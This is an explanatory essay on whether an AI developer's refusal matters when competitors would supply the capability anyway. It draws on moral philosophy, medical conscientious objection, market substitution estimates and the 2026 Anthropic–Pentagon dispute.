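# Does an AI developer's refusal matter if a competitor will supply the capability anyway?

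## The objection, and what a refusal can change

The replaceability objection is the claim that a refusal achieves nothing because someone else will supply the same thing. The argument is familiar from debates about weapons work and the arms trade, and people now also make it when an artificial intelligence (AI) company declines a use it considers harmful. A refusal here means a developer's decision not to supply a use or capability, whether by declining a contract, withholding a release or training a model to decline requests. People who raise the objection can agree that the use is harmful and still ask what anyone gains from one company's refusal if a competitor does the work.

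In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the US military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense insisted on access for all lawful purposes and turned to other suppliers. By September, a senior official said about 90% of classified systems had already switched, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

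Suppliers also apply the argument to themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told the New York Times in 2023 that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Anthropic relies on a version of it too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, explains that Anthropic builds a technology it considers dangerous because, "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier. A company can consistently accept the argument for building AI and reject it for a particular contract, since the facts about who else would step in may differ.

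### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. If the developer refuses, another supplier will provide the capability to the same user.
2. The substitute will arrive at once, work equally well and come on the same terms, so it will do the same harm.
3. The refusal will have no other effect that matters, for instance on what rivals or lawmakers do later.
4. Supplying something is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.
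5. Conclusion: the refusal achieves nothing, and the developer does no wrong by supplying.

Premises 1 to 3 are factual, and together they amount to the claim that the counterfactual effect of the refusal is zero. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens after a refusal and what would have happened without it. The philosopher MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, calculates this difference for careers. A charity worker who saves ten lives a week makes a difference of only one life a week if the next candidate would have saved nine. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm, so an engineer at a petrochemical company makes nobody worse off if her replacement would have caused the same emissions.

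Premise 4 is a moral claim, so no study of markets could settle it. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), a post by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the counterexample that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. Anyone who agrees can accept every prediction about rivals and still refuse. They may want to avoid complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Or they may be conscientious objectors, who decline to take part in a lawful or required act because they judge it wrong.

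Jonathan Glover accepted something close to premise 4 in a much-discussed 1975 philosophy paper. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary, he held that an action that makes no difference is not wrong, but that people often misjudge which actions those are. He called one source of error a size illusion: a donor who cannot end a famine wrongly concludes that the donation helps nobody. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. A refusal that fails to stop a surveillance programme may still spare the people the programme would have caught in its first months.

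Premise 4 has an awkward consequence when several companies could each do the work. Each can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing, yet the harm would not occur if they all refused. No company is pivotal, meaning that no single company's choice decides whether the harm occurs. Forcehimes and Semrau (2015), in *The Difference We Make*, describe such no-difference cases as a troubling possibility for any theory that judges acts by their consequences.

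Objectors often want the stronger conclusion that the developer *should* supply the capability. For that, they also need to show that a developer that refuses loses money or influence it would have put to good use. *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, a February 2026 commentary in Just Security that urged other companies to stand with Anthropic, attributes a cruder version of the argument to a short-sighted executive, who reasons that if the Pentagon is going to deploy AI anyway, it may as well deploy his.

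### Three kinds of refusal

How plausible the factual premises are depends a good deal on what the developer refuses.

A developer may keep its model on sale but refuse a particular purpose or buyer. Anthropic did this in its stand against the military, and earlier when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The earlier decision cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue, according to its chief executive (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). In such cases rivals may already have a comparable product. If they do, much of the replacement delay, the time between a refusal and a substitute of similar quality being in use, is spent on contracts, security approval and fitting the new model into the customer's systems.

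A developer may instead withhold a capability from all outside customers. Another laboratory then has to develop a substitute, and the delay depends on how far behind that laboratory is and whether it is trying to build one. If the laboratory sells access to the substitute on its own servers, it can later withdraw it, but it cannot do so after releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

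The smallest refusal is a model declining a single request. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defines this kind of refusal as whatever makes a model answer a query without giving any real information. The developer creates it through training or through separate classifier programs that detect harmful topics. The user may still find a substitute within seconds by rewording the question, trying another model or searching the web.

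That makes a model's refusal look like the weakest of the three, but the developer is in effect setting a rule for everyone who sends the same message. Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different users sending one request, and treat the model's answers as closer to policies than to individual choices. Some of those users will find the answer elsewhere, but others may give up or lack the skill to piece it together. The counterfactual effect is the total over all of them. The constitution lists counterfactual impact among the factors Claude should weigh, with freely available information as the example. It does not treat availability as decisive, since Claude should still hesitate to give step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases even if the user could find them elsewhere.

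### What a refusal can change

Most obviously, a refusal can change the total amount of harm. This depends on the substitution rate, the share of the withheld supply that other suppliers make up. In an ordinary market, that rate varies with how strongly buyers and rival sellers respond to price. Considering only one replacement can also be too simple. *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd's (2012) thesis on replaceability, describes an Iteration Effect, in which the person who fills a vacancy leaves another one behind and someone else fills that, so a full account has to add up the whole chain. A rival that takes on a military contract likewise moves engineers and computing capacity from other work, which may have been better or worse.

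A refusal can delay a capability even if rivals eventually supply all of it. The delay is most valuable when it leaves time for something useful, such as a new law or a defence against the misuse, or when the harm is tied to a particular event, such as an election. If nothing useful happens in that time, the gain is limited to avoiding the harm that would have occurred during the delay.

The substitute may differ in quality, and a worse one is not always safer. Amodei opposes mass surveillance because AI would make it work at massive scale, so a weaker model would presumably do less damage. But he opposes fully autonomous weapons for now because current models are not reliable enough to power them, so a weaker model would do more damage there. A replacement supplier might accept any use, or it might write similar limits into its own contract. During the 2026 dispute, OpenAI's chief executive,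 Sam Altman, told his staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

The best argument for staying in also rests on quality and terms. MacAskill gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, kept them deliberately inefficient, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. If he had refused on principle, a more effective supplier would have taken over. Bernard Williams describes a similar case, in which a far more zealous candidate will take a job making chemical weapons if the chemist George turns it down. Schindler's case depends on the supplier being able to quietly do the job badly, or at least make it less harmful. An AI company may be unable to do either once a customer runs the model on the customer's own terms inside classified systems.

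A refusal can change what others do. It may work as a costly signal, persuading rivals, employees or legislators that the danger is real because an insincere developer would not accept the loss. It can also change what companies expect of each other. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter accusing the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). A company that would refuse if not for that fear could be more willing to do so once a rival had firmly refused. But a refusal can also have the opposite effect, since the gap it leaves in the market may draw in a firm that would otherwise have stayed out.

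Finally, a refusal affects the developer that refuses. It loses revenue and perhaps a say in how the customer uses AI, and it may face retaliation. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, for example, and a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Supplying the capability also has drawbacks, including damage to the supplier's reputation and to the credibility of its other commitments.

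### A worked example

Some invented figures help show how these effects combine. Suppose a use causes 100 units of harm a year, and harm is proportional to effectiveness. The developer refuses, and a substitute that is 90% as effective arrives after seven months.

In the first year, there is no harm for seven months. The substitute then causes harm at a rate of 90 units a year for the remaining five months, which comes to 90 × 5/12 = 37.5 units. The original would have caused 100 units a year, so the refusal averts 62.5 units in the first year and 10 units in every later year.

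More generally, let H be the yearly harm from the original, q the harm from the substitute as a fraction of that, and d the replacement delay in years. Over a period of T years, with T at least as long as d:

harm averted = H × [T × (1 − q) + q × d]

The q × d term is the one-time gain from delay, which is 52.5 units here. The other term is the gain from the substitute being inferior, which is 10 units a year for as long as it remains inferior. The substitution rate is 37.5% over the first year and 90% in the second. An objector who looks only at the second year concludes that the refusal hardly matters.

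| Substitute | Averted in year 1 | Averted in each later year | Averted over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seven months, 90% as harmful | 62.5 | 10 | 102.5 |
| After seven months, equally harmful | 58.3 | 0 | 58.3 |
| At once, equally harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At once, 120% as harmful | −20 | −20 | −100 |
| After seven months, 120% as harmful | 50 | −20 | −30 |

A refusal has no effect, as the objector claims, only if a competitor immediately supplies an equal substitute. If a more reckless competitor steps in at once, the refusal makes things worse. If that competitor needs seven months to start, the refusal does good at first, but its cumulative effect becomes negative after three and a half years.

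The calculation counts only harm from the use itself. If the use also does good, the refusal delays or reduces that good in the same way. Effects on the refuser can also change the result. Suppose the contract would have paid for safety work that prevents 15 units of harm a year elsewhere. In the original example, the refusal would then still reduce harm overall in the first year but do 5 units of net harm in each later year. It could reduce harm in those later years too if the signal it sent led one rival to adopt stricter terms.

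### Why "someone else would" needs evidence

The numbers above are stipulated. In a real case, nobody knows q or d when the developer has to decide, so "someone else would" is a forecast of both. That forecast often goes untested, because when a company supplies the capability, no one finds out whether a rival would have done so.

In its early years, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job was typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. In a 2015 post, it called that view misleadingly simple and apologised. Replaceability means a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, it argued, "But we don't know how much less". The employer may find nobody suitable at the same salary, or the replacement may be noticeably worse. Even if the true impact is half of what it appears to be, a job that appears to do great harm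 still does a lot of harm.

Self-interest is another reason to check the forecast. *If I don't do it somebody else will*, an essay from Butterflies and Wheels, observes that the argument mostly comes up when someone stands to gain from the dubious act or lose by forgoing it. The forecast may still be true, but someone with that stake may not have made it carefully. A company that says a rival would supply the capability should be able to name the rival and say when its product would be ready and on what terms.

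A competitor's ability and willingness to supply a capability can change, so even a good assessment of them can go out of date. Before the 2026 dispute, Claude was the only large language model authorized for the Pentagon's classified networks (Fortune, 2026), so no equal substitute was in place on the day of the refusal. Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018, but eight years later it agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models (Fortune, 2026).

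Several kinds of evidence bear on the objection. Moral philosophy can test premise 4, but not whether a substitute will arrive. Market studies measure substitution rates for goods that vary little between sellers, whereas AI models vary more. Strategic models can identify the conditions under which a refusal changes a rival's behaviour, but other evidence is needed to show whether those conditions hold. In a laboratory experiment, the researcher can add or remove the replacement and observe the outcome in both cases, which is otherwise impossible, but the stakes are small.

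Arms exporters, companies and doctors have refused in cases where the stakes were real and others could supply what they withheld. This record is weaker evidence because refusers choose when to refuse, and may do so most readily when they have least to lose. AI cases are closest to the question. Developers' written rules show how much weight they intend to give to competitors. The dates on which rivals match a withheld capability put an upper limit on how long the refusal could have kept it out of use, since some rivals might have taken just as long anyway.

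## Whether a ready substitute excuses the supplier

Even if a rival would immediately supply an equal substitute, the replaceability objection still depends on the moral premise that supplying something is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse. Philosophers have debated that premise for half a century, mostly using weapons work as the example.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist points out that the work will continue without George, and that if he refuses, the job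 will go to someone with no scruples who would push the research faster. He is making the offer partly because the other man's zeal alarms him.

Here the substitute is both immediate and worse, so refusing adds to the harm. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's happiness, concludes that George should obviously accept. Williams disagrees, objecting that utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine he calls negative responsibility. Under that doctrine, what George ought to do depends on how keen his rival is. He should refuse if the rival would be lazier than him, but since the rival is keen, he must drop a conviction that may be central to his life and spend his days on work he opposes. Williams calls such a demand an attack on a person's integrity because it separates their actions from the convictions they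 take most seriously.

A companion case limits the argument. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim declines, Pedro, a soldier, will kill all twenty. Williams argues that Pedro would be the killer, and that Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot. He still thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot the one captive. He doesn't fully explain why the cases differ, but suggests it may matter that Jim's captives are actual people standing in front of him.

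Williams offers a reason to refuse that holds even when someone else would do the work, though a large enough loss to others can apparently outweigh it. He doesn't say how large that loss must be. A developer that declines surveillance work looks like George if the people affected are scattered and the replacement's effects are uncertain. It looks more like Jim if it knows that a rival's cruder system will kill particular people whom its own would have spared.

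Williams also doubts that George's refusal would set a useful example, because George has no public role and other chemists have probably made up their minds. These reasons apply much less to a large company, and utilitarians have looked for a reply to Williams in the wider effects of refusing.

### Glover on making no difference

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper, defends the view Williams attacks, that consequences settle what we ought to do. He asks when an act really has no consequences.

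Glover begins with acts that have only small effects. Some outcomes have an absolute threshold. A candidate whose opponent has 1,000 votes loses with 999 and wins with 1,001, and further votes don't change the result. Other outcomes are a matter of degree. Someone who runs a heater during a power shortage might lengthen the blackout by a hundredth of a second, too little for anyone to notice. Glover says that such an act falls below a discrimination threshold. He argues that it still counts under a principle of divisibility: if a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it.

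He argues for the principle with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's meal. The next week they find a hundred beans in every bowl, and each bandit takes one bean from each bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from any villager, so anyone who counts unnoticeable harms as zero has to call the second raid harmless.

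The story refutes the excuse that one's own share is too small to matter, but not the excuse that someone else would have done the same. If a spare bandit had been waiting to replace anyone who stayed at home, the villagers would have lost the same beans either way. Similarly, a company that supplies a hundredth of the data for a surveillance system does a hundredth of the harm only if no one else would have supplied that data.

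A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone acted like this. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, thinks the question doesn't help. A full description of the weapons scientist's act is that he takes a job that an equally qualified person would take if he refused. If everyone in that position did the same, the outcome would be the same as if they had all refused. The answer changes if the description leaves out what other people will do, but acting on that answer is sometimes disastrous. A state might disarm because it would be best if all states did, and be destroyed as a result.

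Glover thinks side effects give a stronger reason to refuse. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for useful research instead. Refusing on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons work among colleagues, whereas if he took the job, the applicant who lost out would only complain about the job market. The refuser can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to hold back the work, as Schindler did in his factories, has to deceive his employer every day and may start deceiving other people too. But side effects can also favour accepting. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects influences almost nobody by refusing, while people would have noticed if Bertrand Russell had refused. Leading AI developers are closer to Russell's position, since people would notice their refusal.

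Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls and even fewer buy it. A small party that gains votes looks more electable and gains more. One developer's refusal might likewise encourage a second, which would make a third easier. Glover concedes that people usually can't tell where a spiral starts or how fast it will grow. The possibility of a spiral adds something to the expected value of refusing, but he gives no way to estimate how much.

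Some people would refuse even if every side effect favoured accepting. Glover names their principle after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, whose Nobel lecture urged people to let the lie come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through them. Glover objects that when people refuse in order to avoid doing wrong themselves, others usually suffer for it. He recalls a story in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel is pulling a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire by an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. He adds that we can admire someone who cannot bring himself to shoot a captive and still think he chose wrongly.

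The complaint against refusing is fair in Jim's case, where nineteen people die who could have lived. It has much less force when the substitute is exactly equal, because refusing then leaves only the refuser worse off, along with anyone the refuser would have helped with the money. An objector who shows that refusing makes no difference to the victims has also shown that it doesn't harm them. The developer then needs only a modest reason to refuse, and not wanting to be the one who supplies the capability may be enough.

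Stating Glover's position openly also creates a problem, because if people generally believed that a ready substitute excuses harmful work, many would apply the idea carelessly or to suit themselves. Glover accepts that a consequentialist may therefore have to keep some of this reasoning private. A lone scientist can do that more easily than a company with published rules and thousands of staff, whose rivals could also cite the same rule to justify their own sales.

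### When each supplier can point to the other

The claim that a harmful act must make things worse is hard to defend when two people do the same harm at once. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives an example in which X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither gunman made the victim worse off, so if we judge each act by itself, neither seems wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The set includes only the acts of the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without that limit, someone uninvolved, such as Fred Astaire, could count as one of the killers, since the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

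Two companies that both sell targeting software to an abusive army fit this pattern well. The usual replaceability case is less clear because only one company supplies the software. The other would have done so if the first had refused, but it has not yet done anything to the victims. It belongs to the group only if bidding for the contract, or telling the customer it is available, counts as one of the acts.

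Four years later, Parfit (1988) changed his mind about groups and argued in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He ties blame to what the agent had reason to expect, rather than to what the act in fact brings about. If neither gunman knew about the other, each expected to kill and is as guilty as any murderer. If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each did wrong in agreeing, because the death was not yet certain. If each only knew that the other was about to fire, the verdict on each depends on his motives and on whether there was any chance that the other would hold back.

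That last condition can be turned into a rough test for suppliers. Suppose two companies could each do a job that causes harm H, so that the harm occurs unless both refuse. Let p be the probability that the rival refuses too, and c the good that a company gives up by refusing, measured in the same units as H. Refusing prevents an expected harm of p × H, so it is the better choice whenever

p × H > c

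If refusing sacrifices nothing, any chance that the rival will also refuse is enough to justify it. Parfit calls this a Flat Valley, because a lone refusal cannot make things worse and might help. If H is 100 units and refusing sacrifices 5 units of good, the chance has to exceed 5%. Below that, refusing makes the expected outcome slightly worse, because the good sacrificed exceeds the expected benefit. The formula treats p as fixed, but a company may raise it by announcing its refusal first.

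*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a more recent reply to Parfit, also rejects the appeal to groups, but suggests that the agents' intentions separate wrongful from permissible acts in such cases. This view easily handles two gunmen who both want their victim dead. It is harder to apply to a company that wants only the revenue and doesn't care whether the customer ever uses the product.

### Taking the work in order to do good

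MacAskill argues that it is often ethically better to take a lucrative job in a controversial industry and give much of the money away than to earn less in a harmless one. One objection is that this is like killing a patient to transplant her organs into five others. He replies that the patient would otherwise have lived, whereas an oil engineer with a ready replacement leaves nobody worse off by taking the job. The people she supposedly harms may even gain if her donations reach them, and he says they would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation.

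A ready substitute excuses a worker only when both would harm the same people. MacAskill discusses a trader whose speculation on wheat prices hurts the poor. Her trades differ from those her replacement would have made, so some people suffer who otherwise would not. He thinks the job can still be justified, provided that the harm is an unintended side effect and that she either does less harm than the replacement or does much more good with the proceeds. Many AI contracts resemble the trader's case. Two surveillance models will make different mistakes, so a person wrongly detained because of one might not have been flagged by the other.

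MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George's integrity. But many people have no deep commitment against the industry they would work in, and others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may be averse to working for an oil company because such work normally increases emissions. If her taking the job would not increase them, and her salary would fund climate projects, her aversion no longer serves her commitment to the climate. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

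He does not extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as those of a hit man or a concentration camp guard. Partly this is because a decent person would probably be unable to do the job, and partly because the moral reasons against it are much stronger. But hit men are replaceable too, so we can't use replaceability to tell which jobs are reprehensible and which are merely controversial. We have to judge how bad the work is before we know whether the argument applies, and a developer and its critics often disagree about how bad its work is.

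The argument also holds only if the money does good. MacAskill admits that people may burn out or absorb their colleagues' values, and suggests a public pledge or a legally binding deed to give. A company that defends a harmful contract by pointing to the safety research it will fund could likewise commit the profits to that research in advance. Otherwise the defence relies on the company's forecast of its own behaviour, made when it has a strong incentive to be optimistic.

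### The arms maker and the weapons designer

In *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, Duncan MacIntosh defends the arms industry without arguing that another supplier would step in. In his parable, a sniper has wounded one soldier and shoots each comrade who tries to rescue him. The rest of the platoon is too loyal to retreat without him. A psychopath in the platoon, who cares only about getting home, kills the wounded man, and the others can then leave. MacIntosh concludes that an amoral person can sometimes bring about the best outcome while everyone else keeps their scruples. He calls this a division of moral labour.

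MacIntosh thinks arms makers do something similar by selling to whoever can pay. When two sides are locked in an endless war and neither is clearly in the right, a sale to the richer one can end it. He adds that good societies tend to be wealthy, since rights and the rule of law help economies grow, so selling to the highest bidder usually favours the better side. A vicious regime might strike oil, but he replies that outsiders often can't tell who is in the right, and that evil regimes eventually lose their wealth or their wars. He admits that "eventually" is hard to define, and anyone the regime kills in the meantime does not benefit from its later collapse. He considers retreating to the weaker claim that dealers should refuse clearly evil buyers and sell freely only in unclear cases.

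Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that the world needs some unscrupulous suppliers, which gives a company with scruples no reason to become one. The division of labour depends on most people having scruples and acting on them. Elsewhere in the essay, MacIntosh shows that doing a job badly can be right by using a version of George's case in which George is a poor chemist who would set the project back by years. In the original, George's appointment helps only because the other candidate is keener. For a company, MacIntosh's version would mean supplying a poor product, while the original would mean only being less enthusiastic than a rival.

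John Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, comes close to the opposite conclusion. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle to defend the Soviet Union and in old age was distressed to see it used on civilians. Leo Szilard pressed for research on the atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one. By the time the bombs were ready, it was clear that Germany had no such programme, but the United States dropped two of them on Japan. Forge argues that weapons research produces designs, which outlast the emergency that justified them. A researcher can't avoid this problem by working only on defensive or precise weapons, because an aggressor also needs defences against retaliation, and a guided bomb that can spare a hospital can also be aimed at it.

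Forge relies on what he calls the means principle, which forbids knowingly equipping other people to do unjustified harm. He doesn't discuss replaceability, but a ready substitute is little excuse under this principle, because it concerns what a person provides and not what the victims would have suffered otherwise. He advises researchers to work on weapons only under immediate threat of attack, and to keep the patents so that they can withdraw the licence afterwards. An AI developer has similar control over a model on its own servers, but not over one whose weights it has released.

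The means principle is easiest to apply in a weapons laboratory, where everyone knows what the product is for. A developer of general-purpose AI knows that some of its millions of users will do harm, but not which ones. Read strictly, the principle would forbid supplying almost any powerful tool, so it seems to need a limit, such as applying only when the supplier knows of a particular harmful use. MacAskill would also object that the principle would stop George from taking the job even if his presence slowed the research and saved lives.

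### Complicity without making the difference

Most people would blame the lookout at a burglary even if the burglars could have managed without him. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin try to explain such judgements in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They argue that someone is complicit if they knowingly contribute to another person's wrongdoing, and the contribution could have been essential in some plausible way for the wrong to come about, even if it wasn't necessary as things turned out. Merely approving of a murder afterwards is therefore not complicity, but lending the murderer the gun he uses is, even if he had another in the car.

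On this view, complicity comes in degrees, depending on how bad the main wrong is, how central the contribution was, how much the helper knew, how freely they acted and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A company that tunes a model to pick out dissidents for a police force is more complicit than one that sells the same force its email service. A competitor ready to supply the same capability changes none of these factors very much.

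Some legal philosophers disagree, holding that an accomplice must make a difference, though only through the main wrongdoer's actions. Many suppliers would still count as accomplices under this stricter view, because a particular model may affect how fast a customer works or whom the customer targets, even when the customer could have bought another.

Lepora and Goodin think complicity can sometimes be justified. One of their main examples is the aid effort in refugee camps after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. People who had organised the killings controlled many of the camps and diverted supplies. Agencies that stayed helped these people, but they also fed refugees, and that good could outweigh the wrong. Complicity gives a developer a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on what its rivals do. But it doesn't show that refusing prevents anything, and a developer that could do enough good by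 staying involved might be right to accept complicity.

### Doctors who decline

People in medicine have argued for decades about professionals who refuse lawful work. In *Conscientious objection in medicine* (2006), Julian Savulescu argues that doctors' personal values should not determine what care patients receive, and that people who will not provide legal and beneficial treatment should not become doctors. We would not let an intensive care doctor turn away patients over 70 because he thought they had lived long enough, and Savulescu sees no reason to be more lenient when the objection is religious. But even he would let a few doctors opt out of a procedure if plenty of others were willing and the service did not suffer.

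Mark Wicclair defends a limited right to object in *Conscientious Objection in Health Care* (2011). His main ground, like Williams's, is moral integrity. Making doctors act against their core convictions can seriously harm them, and a profession that drives them out may lose members worth keeping. He would not allow an objection that denies patients timely information and care or overburdens colleagues. He has also argued that an objection carries more weight when it appeals to values that medicine recognises. Amodei's claim that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons is a somewhat similar appeal, since it invokes an engineering standard as well as a personal conviction.

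Dan Brock discusses a widely used compromise in *Conscientious refusal by physicians and pharmacists* (2008). A professional may decline a service if she tells the patient about it, refers the patient to someone who will provide it, and does not impose an unreasonable burden by doing so. Brock reasons that the duty to make lawful care available falls on the profession as a whole, so one member can step aside as long as others meet it.

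A doctor's refusal is acceptable under this compromise because a substitute exists, which is the same fact that supposedly makes a developer's refusal pointless. The substitute also makes the doctor's refusal less effective, since the patient still gets the procedure if the referral works as intended. A doctor who is the only provider for hundreds of miles could prevent the procedure, but the compromise does not allow her to refuse. Anyone who wants a refusal to stop something is therefore asking for more than the usual right of conscientious objection, which protects people from having to take part.

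The same reasoning weakens the position of a customer who calls a refusal pointless and also wants to punish it. The customer loses little by tolerating the refusal if rivals are ready to do the work, and if they aren't, the refusal may well matter. The customer can still complain about the cost of switching, or about a supplier that pulls out halfway through, but those complaints justify requiring notice and an orderly handover more than forcing the supplier to do the work.

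The comparison with medicine has limits. Doctors owe the public access because they hold a licensed monopoly over treatments that patients may urgently need. AI companies hold no such licence, so their duty to supply is weaker. A medical service is also usually meant to help the person who asks for it, whereas the people a surveillance system might harm are not the customer. A government may reply that national defence is as urgent as any patient's need, and that elected officials should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. That reply is strongest when no other supplier can meet the need.

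### Whether a company has a conscience, and whether it may refer

A company cannot feel guilt, so the integrity argument does not transfer to it directly. Parfit held that only individuals can be blamed, and that a group's decision consists only of its members' decisions. MacIntosh assumes the opposite for the sake of argument, treating an arms company as having a psychopathic group psychology even though most of its employees are conscientious. Defenders of religious hospitals take a middle position, arguing that a hospital has a founding mission and settled rules, and that making it break them damages something like integrity.

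A corporate refusal can also protect the consciences of people who work there. The engineers who would have to adapt a model for a surveillance programme can have commitments as deep as George's, and some may have joined because the company promised not to do such work. But executives who refuse also decide for staff who would gladly have taken the contract. No one can inspect a company's sincerity directly, but it is more believable if the company had the rule before the dispute, applies it to friendly customers as well as hostile ones, and keeps to it when that is expensive.

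If a company may refuse, it still has to decide whether to refer the customer to a rival. Brock's compromise would require a doctor to refer the patient. Many doctors who object to abortion reply that a referral makes them complicit, and Lepora and Goodin's account gives them some support, since a referral is a knowing contribution that could turn out to be essential. For a developer, a helpful referral also shortens the replacement delay, which accounts for much of what a lone refusal can achieve.

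Whether a company that refuses a customer can consistently name a willing competitor depends on why it refused. If it objects only to taking part, like a pacifist who accepts that others will fight, naming one is consistent with its position. If it believes the use is seriously wrong whoever supplies it, naming one undermines the refusal, though it can still tell the customer what it will not do so that the customer does not rely on it by mistake. Helping to move the customer's existing systems to a competitor may be justified when a sudden withdrawal would endanger people who depend on the harmless parts of the service, but the company could limit its help to those parts.

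## How much of a withheld supply the market replaces

Economists can use supply and demand theory to estimate a substitution rate before anyone refuses. They have done this most thoroughly for oil and coal, where officials have often argued that leaving fuel in the ground is futile because other producers will extract the same amount.

### The standard calculation

When a supplier withdraws, the product becomes scarcer and its price rises. Buyers purchase less, and the remaining suppliers sell more because they can now earn more. The price stops rising once the drop in purchases and the extra sales add up to the amount withdrawn.

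An elasticity measures the size of each reaction as the percentage change in quantity when the price rises by 1%. If buyers purchase 0.5% less, the elasticity of demand, D, is 0.5. (Economists write it as −0.5, but only the size matters here.) If the other suppliers sell 1.5% more, their elasticity of supply, S, is 1.5.

Suppose buyers purchase 100 units a year and a small supplier withdraws 2 of them. A price rise of about 1% balances the market again, because rivals add 1.5 units and buyers give up 0.5. The substitution rate is 75%, and nobody ever replaces the other quarter. In general, a price rise of x% cuts purchases by D × x% and raises rivals' sales by S × x%. The two have to add up to the amount withheld, so:

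fall in consumption = amount withheld × D / (D + S)

substitution rate = S / (D + S)

Neither formula includes the supplier's market share. When a company with a thousandth of the market withholds supply, the price barely rises, but every buyer faces the increase, so total consumption still falls by a quarter of what the company withheld. Glover's bandits, who each took one bean from every bowl, did harm in the same way. Both formulas apply only if the supplier would otherwise have made the sale, since withdrawing an offer that nobody wanted changes nothing.

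The substitution rate reaches 100% only if D is zero, meaning buyers purchase the same amount at any price, or S is infinite, meaning rivals can expand without limit at today's price. Economists call this perfect substitution.

The substitute may also be more or less harmful than the original. If q is again its harm as a fraction of the original's, the share of the harm that the refusal averts is 1 − q × S / (D + S). In the example, the refusal averts a quarter of the harm if the substitute is equally harmful and a tenth if it is 20% worse. The refusal increases total harm only if the substitute is more than a third worse.

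Both elasticities tend to be small at first because buyers and sellers need time to adjust. If rivals need years to build capacity while buyers can cut back within weeks, most of the withheld supply will go unreplaced at first, even if rivals eventually replace nearly all of it.

### Estimates for oil and coal

Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) collected published elasticities for crude oil in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*. The 21 demand estimates averaged 0.33 and the nine supply estimates averaged 0.42. That gives a substitution rate of 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.33), or 56%, so each barrel withheld cuts world consumption by about 0.44 barrels.

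The analysis also accounted for some oil being dirtier than other oil. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes emissions of about 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. Leaving it in the ground saves about 350 kilograms if average oil replaces it, but only 280 if the replacement comes from other oil sands. Withholding oil reduced emissions in nearly 99% of 1.53 million simulations with varying assumptions.

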